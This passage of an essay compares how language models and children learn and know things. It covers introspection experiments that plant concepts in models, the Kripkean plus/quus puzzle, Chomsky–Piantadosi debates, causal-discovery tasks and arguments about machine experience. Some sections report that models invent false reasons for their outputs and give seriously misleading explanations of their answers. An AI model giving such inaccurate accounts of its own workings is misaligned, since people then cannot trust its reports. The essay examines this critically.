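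Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's influential 1977 account of human introspection, in which people make up explanations afterwards. The correct answers may come mostly from the pattern making the model more likely to produce the right word. When the researchers stopped adding the pattern before the model began its reply, the model named the concept far less often.

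They also found that some of the yeses reflected a general bias toward saying yes. At one of the settings they trusted most, planting a concept led Qwen to say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In 16% of its coherent replies to another question, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed to either of these claims, so the bias doesn't explain all of its reports. It may explain them in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that planting a concept made such models more likely to say yes to unrelated factual questions, by as much as it did for questions about injected thoughts.

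In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted a concept at one of ten positions in the text, or nowhere. They then asked the model to name the position or answer "none", instead of asking a yes-or-no question. Three small models did much better than the 10% expected from guessing, although the researchers had selected concepts that worked well in earlier trials. The models also gave many false alarms. When the position labels were shuffled, one model reported a planted concept in 87% of the trials that had none.

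Zou and colleagues used activation patching to find one small group of attention components that affected whether the model reported a change and another that affected which position it named. This is better evidence that the reports depend on the planted activity than the answers alone provide.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026) tested whether a model that takes images can tell a planted concept from something it sees. The model succeeded in 34.7% of trials. Its success rate fell to 10% when the instructions no longer included a sentence distinguishing thoughts from images, and to zero when the question about the planted concept came before the question about what was in the picture.

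| Study | Model | Result with a planted concept | False alarms without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% noticed and named | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3, 235 billion weights | up to 54% noticed, up to 14% named | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | up to 32% noticed, up to 13% named | 0 of 50 |
| Zou and colleagues | three models, 4 to 12 billion weights | 44% to 66% found the position, on average | 11% to 37%, on average |
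| *Did I See It or Think It?* | model that takes images | 0% to 35%, depending on the wording | 0 of 62 |

The false-alarm rates of zero come from few trials. A model whose true rate is 3% would have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials. With only 30 trials, a model whose true rate is about 10% would have the same chance.

A model can also fail to report activity that affects what it does. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) planted a pattern associated with pain. The pattern changed the models' behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it at the point where the answer formed. They could also train a model to name it without error. Without this training, the models reported it at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in comparable control conditions.

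Researchers disagree about whether noticing a planted concept counts as introspection. According to Zou and colleagues, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that the results fit a general ability to detect anomalies, and calls for evidence of a second process that monitors the first. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is introspective if the report depends on that change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. Their position seems reasonable, since a child with a stomach ache has noticed something about her own state even if she can't say what is wrong. But a learner that can detect only that something is odd can't report what it knows.

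### Borrowed explanations

A model's training text is full of people describing how they think, remember and do sums. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) cites Robert Long's argument that this makes a model's self-reports unreliable, because models learn to reproduce such text rather than to describe themselves accurately. For example, a model trained on thousands of explanations of carrying in addition can produce another one, whether or not it adds that way itself.

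Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a true report and an invented one can appear together. He inserted the word "bread" as a model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally answered that it was an accident. If he had also added the pattern for "bread" to its activity before the reply, it tended to answer that it had meant to say the word, and it invented a reason for saying it. Its answer about intention depended on its earlier activity, but the reason it gave had nothing to do with the real cause, which was Lindsey's intervention.

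Children also borrow the words they use to describe their own minds. A three-year-old may say "I forgot" because adults say it when they can't answer. Lyon and Flavell (1994), in *Young children's understanding of "remember" and "forget"*, found that four-year-olds, but not three-year-olds, understood that a person who forgot something must have known it before. According to *Subjective Experience of Episodic Memory and Metacognition*, even six- and seven-year-olds find it hard to say whether they remember something or it just seems familiar.

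A borrowed explanation is easier to detect in a child, because she often gets the words wrong, as in "a plain thing that goes in the air." The model correctly describes how to add 36 and 59 by carrying, so a listener has no reason to doubt that it added them that way.

One way to detect a borrowed account is to ask whether an outsider could have given it. *Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that can't be derived from the training data. The paper compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. It reports that models predicted themselves better than equally trained observers did, but struggled to do so on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story.

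### How much weight can a self-report bear?

Explanations can be useful even if they don't describe the internal process. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked models to predict what another model would do, with and without that model's explanation of an earlier answer. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This suggests that explanations contain information about which considerations affect a model's answers, although the study also found some explanations that were seriously misleading.

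Evidence about stored knowledge is much harder to get from the planting experiments. They test whether a model can report activity that is present while it answers, but what it has learned is in its weights, and it could not work out most of those from that activity. Even a model that named every planted concept correctly might be unable to say how it stores the fact that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German. As far as anyone knows, people are in the same position, because they have no sense that detects the strength of their synapses.

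A self-report is therefore best treated as a hypothesis that needs a separate test. If a child says she knows what a wug is, someone can ask her to pick one out. When a model's explanation of a sum includes carrying the 1, researchers can check whether its internal computation included that step. If no such test is possible, a fluent explanation should add very little confidence, especially if the learner could have heard or read it elsewhere.

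A learner's wrong report about how it knows something is also weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. The four-year-old who says she has always known about tigers' stripes still knows about them, and Claude's answer of 95 was right. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found a similar result for grammar. It asked 21 open models about grammar and compared their answers with the probabilities they gave to the sentences. The models failed this test of introspection. Asking a learner for the plural of "tass", as Berko did, is still a better way to find out which plural rule it uses than asking it to state the rule.

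## What can a likeness in learning show about what a model knows?

If a learner's account of itself is weak evidence of what it knows, perhaps the way it learned is better evidence. People who compare models with children often reason like this:

1. Children learn from examples, and they come to understand words.
2. Language models learn from examples.
3. So language models understand words.

The first two statements are roughly true, but the third doesn't follow from them. It would follow only if anything that learns from examples came to understand words, and a spam filter is a counterexample. It learns from emails that users have marked as junk, and it may learn that "lottery" is a sign of junk, but nobody thinks it understands the word.

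A more careful version of the argument is only that the likeness makes understanding more probable. How much more depends on whether children's understanding comes from learning from examples. Children also have bodies, evolved brains and people who talk with them about their surroundings. Blind children learn to talk well, so sight isn't essential, but nobody can study a child who has no body, or deliberately raise one without company. We therefore can't find out by observing children which of these things understanding depends on.

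The opposite argument has the same gap. A critic who says that models don't understand words because they don't learn as children do assumes there is only one way to come to understand a word.

*Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) rejects the description of models as "stochastic parrots" that manipulate the form of language without understanding it. Its case rests on what models can do with language, so it could be right even if children learn in a completely different way. If "knowing" a word means using it reliably, today's models clearly know a great many words, but whether they know them the way a child does is a question about mechanism.

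### Similar behaviour, different mechanisms

The linguist Philip Resnik warns against assuming that a model and a person who do the same thing do it in the same way. His example is that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins listen for echoes. He also imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading every text ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* replies that a dolphin scientist could still learn a lot from sharks, such as what catching prey requires. This is a good reason to study models, but it still allows for the mechanisms to be different.

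Learners can also get the same examples and learn different rules, so knowing which examples a learner has had is not enough to know what it has learned. The same reply describes a 2018 experiment in which networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule that depends on word order, like moving the first "can" or "is" to the front. In 2025 another group used the same training data with a different training objective, and its models learned the rule that depends on sentence structure.

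Behaviour can mislead in simpler ways too. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, point out that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability about 64 times higher than it gives the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired". The second sentence has rarer words, which lower its probability, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-2 lacks knowledge of grammar. Researchers therefore test grammar with minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical.

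### Plus and quus

Quine's stranger could not tell what "gavagai" referred to. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* to raise a similar doubt about rules, even those as exact as addition. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies his argument to language models.

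Suppose a girl has only ever added numbers below 57, and has always done so correctly. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. Her past sums all fit addition, but they also fit an operation that Kripke called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

If she had meant quus by "plus" all along, she should have said 5. Her record can't show which she meant, as a standard rule of probability makes clear:

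odds of plus against quus after seeing her sums = odds before × (probability of her sums under plus ÷ probability of her sums under quus)

Both rules predict all her past answers, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however many more sums below 57 she does.

If a learner then answers 125, something other than the examples must have favoured plus. Researchers call such leanings inductive biases. Futrell and Mahowald explain that large networks can represent very strange functions, but that training tends to steer them towards simple ones. A child and a network with different biases could therefore learn different rules from the same examples.

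A well-chosen test can rule out some of the rival rules. The children who said "wugs" to Berko could have had either the adult rule for plurals or a simpler one, and their answers for "tass" showed that most had the simpler one. But other rules will still fit the results of any finite set of tests.

Kripke's sceptic also asks what makes 125 the right answer, given what the girl meant before. One reply is that she was disposed to say 125 all along. Barman and colleagues answer that this raises the same question about her disposition, because we still need a reason to call it a disposition for plus. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so the answer someone is disposed to give isn't always the right one.

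An engineer can run a network on 68 + 57 to find out what it is disposed to do. She can also search the weights for anything that processes numbers from 57 upwards differently. But if the network outputs 5, nothing in the weights marks this as a mistake. To call it one, she has to compare it with the answer that people accept.

Kripke finds a solution to the rule-following problem in Wittgenstein. As *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises it, the meaning of a rule lies in public practice and shared standards of correction, not in a private mental fact. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses this idea to argue that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others can evaluate and correct you. Barman and colleagues see a related difference, in that people go on correcting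 a speaker, whereas a test checks a model against a fixed list of past judgments.

Kripke's solution gives a serious reason to think that a child can follow rules and a model can't. But that reason concerns the learner's place among other people, not how it learned. The difference is also less sharp than it first seems, because users object when a chatbot gets a sum wrong, the chatbot can defend or revise its answer, and developers can train later models on such exchanges. Without the solution, Kripke's doubt applies to children as much as to models, so it can't show that only children follow rules.

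Barman and colleagues also tested models on addition. The models were nearly always right with numbers up to the length used in training, but their accuracy collapsed with longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range but didn't remove the collapse. The researchers expect a learner that knew the rule to get worse gradually, because of limited memory or precision. A child who has learned to add in columns can add a ninth digit in the same way as the eighth.

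The collapse in accuracy is good evidence that these models had learned something narrower than addition. Success would have been weaker evidence that they had learned the rule, because their accuracy might still have collapsed on even longer numbers.

### What a network's success says about children

Researchers can also use models to draw conclusions about children. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, work out when this is justified. Their method is to remove some kind of help from a network's training and see whether it still learns.

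One of their examples concerns sentences with several nested clauses, such as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives". Researchers could remove all such sentences from the training text, then test whether the network still prefers "lives" to "live". What the result implies about children depends on what else the network had.

| | The network learns it | The network fails |
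|---|---|---|
| It has no advantage over a child | A child could probably learn it without this help | Unclear, because a child may have something the network lacks |
| It has every advantage a child has | Unclear, because it may have something a child lacks | A child would probably fail without this help |

Warstadt and Bowman expect to learn more from a network's successes than from its failures, because it is easier to take away a network's advantages over a child than to give it a child's senses and social interaction.

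The most capable chatbots fit neither row, because they lack some of a child's advantages but learned from far more words than any child hears. Their success may depend on those extra words, so they are among the least informative models about what children need to learn language.

The table also shows the flaw in the argument from analogy, which treats the child's success as evidence about the model. The child has senses, a body and other people around her. A model trained on text has none of these, so we can't infer from her success whether text alone would be enough.

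### Chomsky, Piantadosi and the middle ground

*The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023) applied Chomsky's view of the mind to chatbots. According to Fortune (2023), Chomsky wrote that the human mind works with "small amounts of information" and seeks to "create explanations" rather than find correlations.

Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, replies that models have discovered grammar without the built-in principles that Chomsky's school considered necessary. He also argues that a trained model is itself a theory of language. Suppose a physicist doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance (r) or with the square of distance. She can write one equation that covers both possibilities:

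force = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

Fitting α to measurements is a way of choosing between the two theories. The first is right if α is close to 1, and the second is right if α is close to 0. According to Piantadosi, training chooses among a vast range of possible theories in the same way, by fitting billions of weights.

But the physicist knows what each value of α means, whereas nobody knows what most of a model's weights mean. Piantadosi accepts that researchers don't deeply understand the models' representations and compares this to early medicine, when people knew that lemons treat scurvy but not why. A trained model may contain a theory of language, but it explains little until someone can work out what that theory is.

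Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, object that the central mystery is how children become fluent after hearing so little language. A model that needed several orders of magnitude more data does not help solve it.

The two sides also argue about "impossible" languages, which break patterns that all human languages seem to share, such as English with part of each sentence reversed. *Large language models are not about natural language* claims that the human language system readily distinguishes real languages from impossible ones. *Mission* (2024) trained models on several impossible versions of English, and Futrell and Mahowald, who worked with its researchers, report that all of them were harder for the models to learn than real English. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points to other results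 in which models learned reversed or partly reversed languages without trouble, and concludes that language models lack humanlike inborn biases.

In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald mention an experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real language. The ability to learn such languages therefore doesn't clearly separate models from people. Even if models learned every impossible language easily, a model trained on English could still know English. Their success would count only against using models to explain why human languages have the forms they do.

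Futrell and Mahowald take a position between the two camps. They regard models as working proof that a system can process language without built-in grammar, but not as a replacement for linguistic theory. They also reject the argument that a system trained on strings of words can represent only strings of words. People learn language from sounds, yet they represent much more than sounds. This answers the argument, but only experiments can show what a particular model represents.

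### Passing on knowledge and finding things out

Gopnik objects to the comparison because models pass on what people already know, whereas children also find things out. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) extend her idea of models as a cultural technology by comparing them with markets and bureaucracies, which also organise information from many people. They say that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. They accept that an artificial system could in principle discover truths for itself, as brains do, but say that current ones are very far from this.

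Some of the evidence for this view came from a test of improvised tools. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, asked children, adults and models how to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The choices included a plant pot, which would help, and a coffee lid, which wouldn't, though people associate it with sleeves. On problems like this, children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time, and adults 96%. The models of the time did much worse and tended to choose the lid.

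Yiu and colleagues also describe experiments with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. Four-year-olds worked out which objects lit it up by trying them. Language models given descriptions of what the children had tried struggled to draw the right conclusions.

Newer models do far better. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), which Gopnik also worked on, adults and models experimented with a similar machine. They had to find out which of four objects worked the machine, and whether it needed all of those objects together or any one of them. Four objects form 2⁴ = 16 possible sets, so with two rules there are 32 possible explanations.

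| Learner | Fully correct when the machine needed all of them | Fully correct when any one was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| Five other models | 1 to 15 of 24 | 11 to 24 of 24 |

GPT-5 was less efficient than the best adults, using an average of 10.4 tests when it succeeded in the harder version, compared with their 8.5. The study didn't test children, who may approach the problem differently. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that earlier models tended to assume any one object would be enough, a bias that adults share but young children don't.

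GPT-5 chose experiments and used the results to work out how an unfamiliar machine operates, which a library catalogue can't do. Its success is hard to reconcile with the claim that models only pass on what people have written. But the task was a small text puzzle. In a talk for the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik said she would revise her view for a system that explored "the actual external world" by itself and changed what it thought as a result.

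Samiei and colleagues also found evidence that exploring helps people learn. In the harder version, 69% of adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. A model in pretraining is more like the watchers, since it gets only records of what people have tried.

Calling models a cultural technology may still correctly describe how people use them. But a schoolteacher also passes on what others have discovered, and she can understand it and make discoveries of her own. So we can't determine what a model knows from its role in a culture.

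### Two kinds of ignorance

Nobody knows how either a child or a model works, and people sometimes use this to defend the comparison. But researchers lack different things in the two cases.

Researchers can read and change a network's weights, copy the network exactly, run the same sentence through it again, and even repeat the training without a particular sentence. They can do none of this with a child's brain. Warstadt and Bowman write that neuroscience needs significant advances before anyone can directly observe whether a proposed inborn mechanism for learning language is present in the brain.

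Researchers can measure everything inside a neural network, but they have only begun to interpret those measurements. They have also only begun to interpret children's brains, and their measurements of them are sparse and imprecise.

Better brain measurements alone would not be enough. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a small worm with 302 neurons, but they still can't fully explain the worm's behaviour, partly because the diagram doesn't show how strong the connections are.

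Some AI researchers doubt that interpretation can succeed even for networks. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* quotes Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, the problem "would have been a solved problem ages ago". Futrell and Mahowald think this is too pessimistic, because a description can be useful without covering every detail. They borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which aliens predict human behaviour perfectly from atomic physics. The aliens know that a body will move towards a café but miss the simpler explanation that the person wants coffee. Similarly, the description that a model keeps track of the subject of a sentence may explain much of how it handles grammar, even if no single group of weights does exactly that.

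Some facts about models are unknown to the public only because companies keep the weights of many leading models private, which prevents outsiders from running experiments that the developers could run. Because such experiments are possible, "nobody knows" is a weaker excuse for a model than for a child. When someone claims that a model stores a certain fact or follows a certain rule, it is often reasonable to ask for an experiment on the model itself.

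### Does the comparison support experience?

Some people wonder whether a model that learns as a child does might also feel something. But how infants learn is not the main reason to think that they have experiences. A newborn has learned very little and can still be in pain. Patients who have lost most of the hippocampus form few new memories but can still feel pain.

We credit infants with experience partly because they have bodies and brains like ours and react to injury much as we do. Yet until the 1980s many doctors operated on newborns with little or no pain relief. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported that premature babies who received a strong painkiller during surgery had smaller hormonal stress responses than those who did not. This evidence helped to change medical practice, and it came from the babies' biology rather than from anything they had learned.

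The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that outward signs of feeling are a much poorer guide with language models than with animals, which he calls the gaming problem. An injured crab that guards its wound didn't learn to do so from descriptions of people in pain. But a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people describe their pain, fears and pleasures, so it can reproduce the signs of feeling whether or not it feels anything.

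Suppose 80% of animals that feel pain guard a wound, but only 10% of animals that don't feel pain do. Seeing an animal guard a wound then multiplies the odds that it feels pain by eight. If a model trained on human text would write "that hurts" equally often with or without pain, its words don't change the odds, just as the girl's sums didn't for plus and quus. Birch concludes only that researchers need another kind of evidence, not that models feel nothing. An infant's cry is better evidence than a model's words because she cries before she has learned what anyone says about pain.

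Other philosophers hold that experience doesn't require biology. David Chalmers asks us to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. Her behaviour would stay the same, and he finds it implausible that her experience would fade or suddenly vanish without her noticing. If he is right, experience depends on how a system is organised, not what it is made of. But the chips copy the organisation of a brain, and a language model doesn't. Critics such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth think that experience may instead depend on being alive, with a body to regulate and sustain.

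In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed features that scientific theories of consciousness treat as important and looked for them in AI systems. They assumed that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, but still found no strong candidate for it among the systems of the time.

How a system learned matters little on either view. If experience requires a living body, a model has no experience, however closely its training resembles a childhood. If organisation is enough, researchers have to examine the model's organisation. For example, according to one theory on the list, a conscious mind has a "global workspace", which makes selected information available to many specialised parts at once. To find out whether a model has one, researchers would have to trace how information moves between its parts. It wouldn't matter whether anyone had corrected the model's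 mistakes as it learned.
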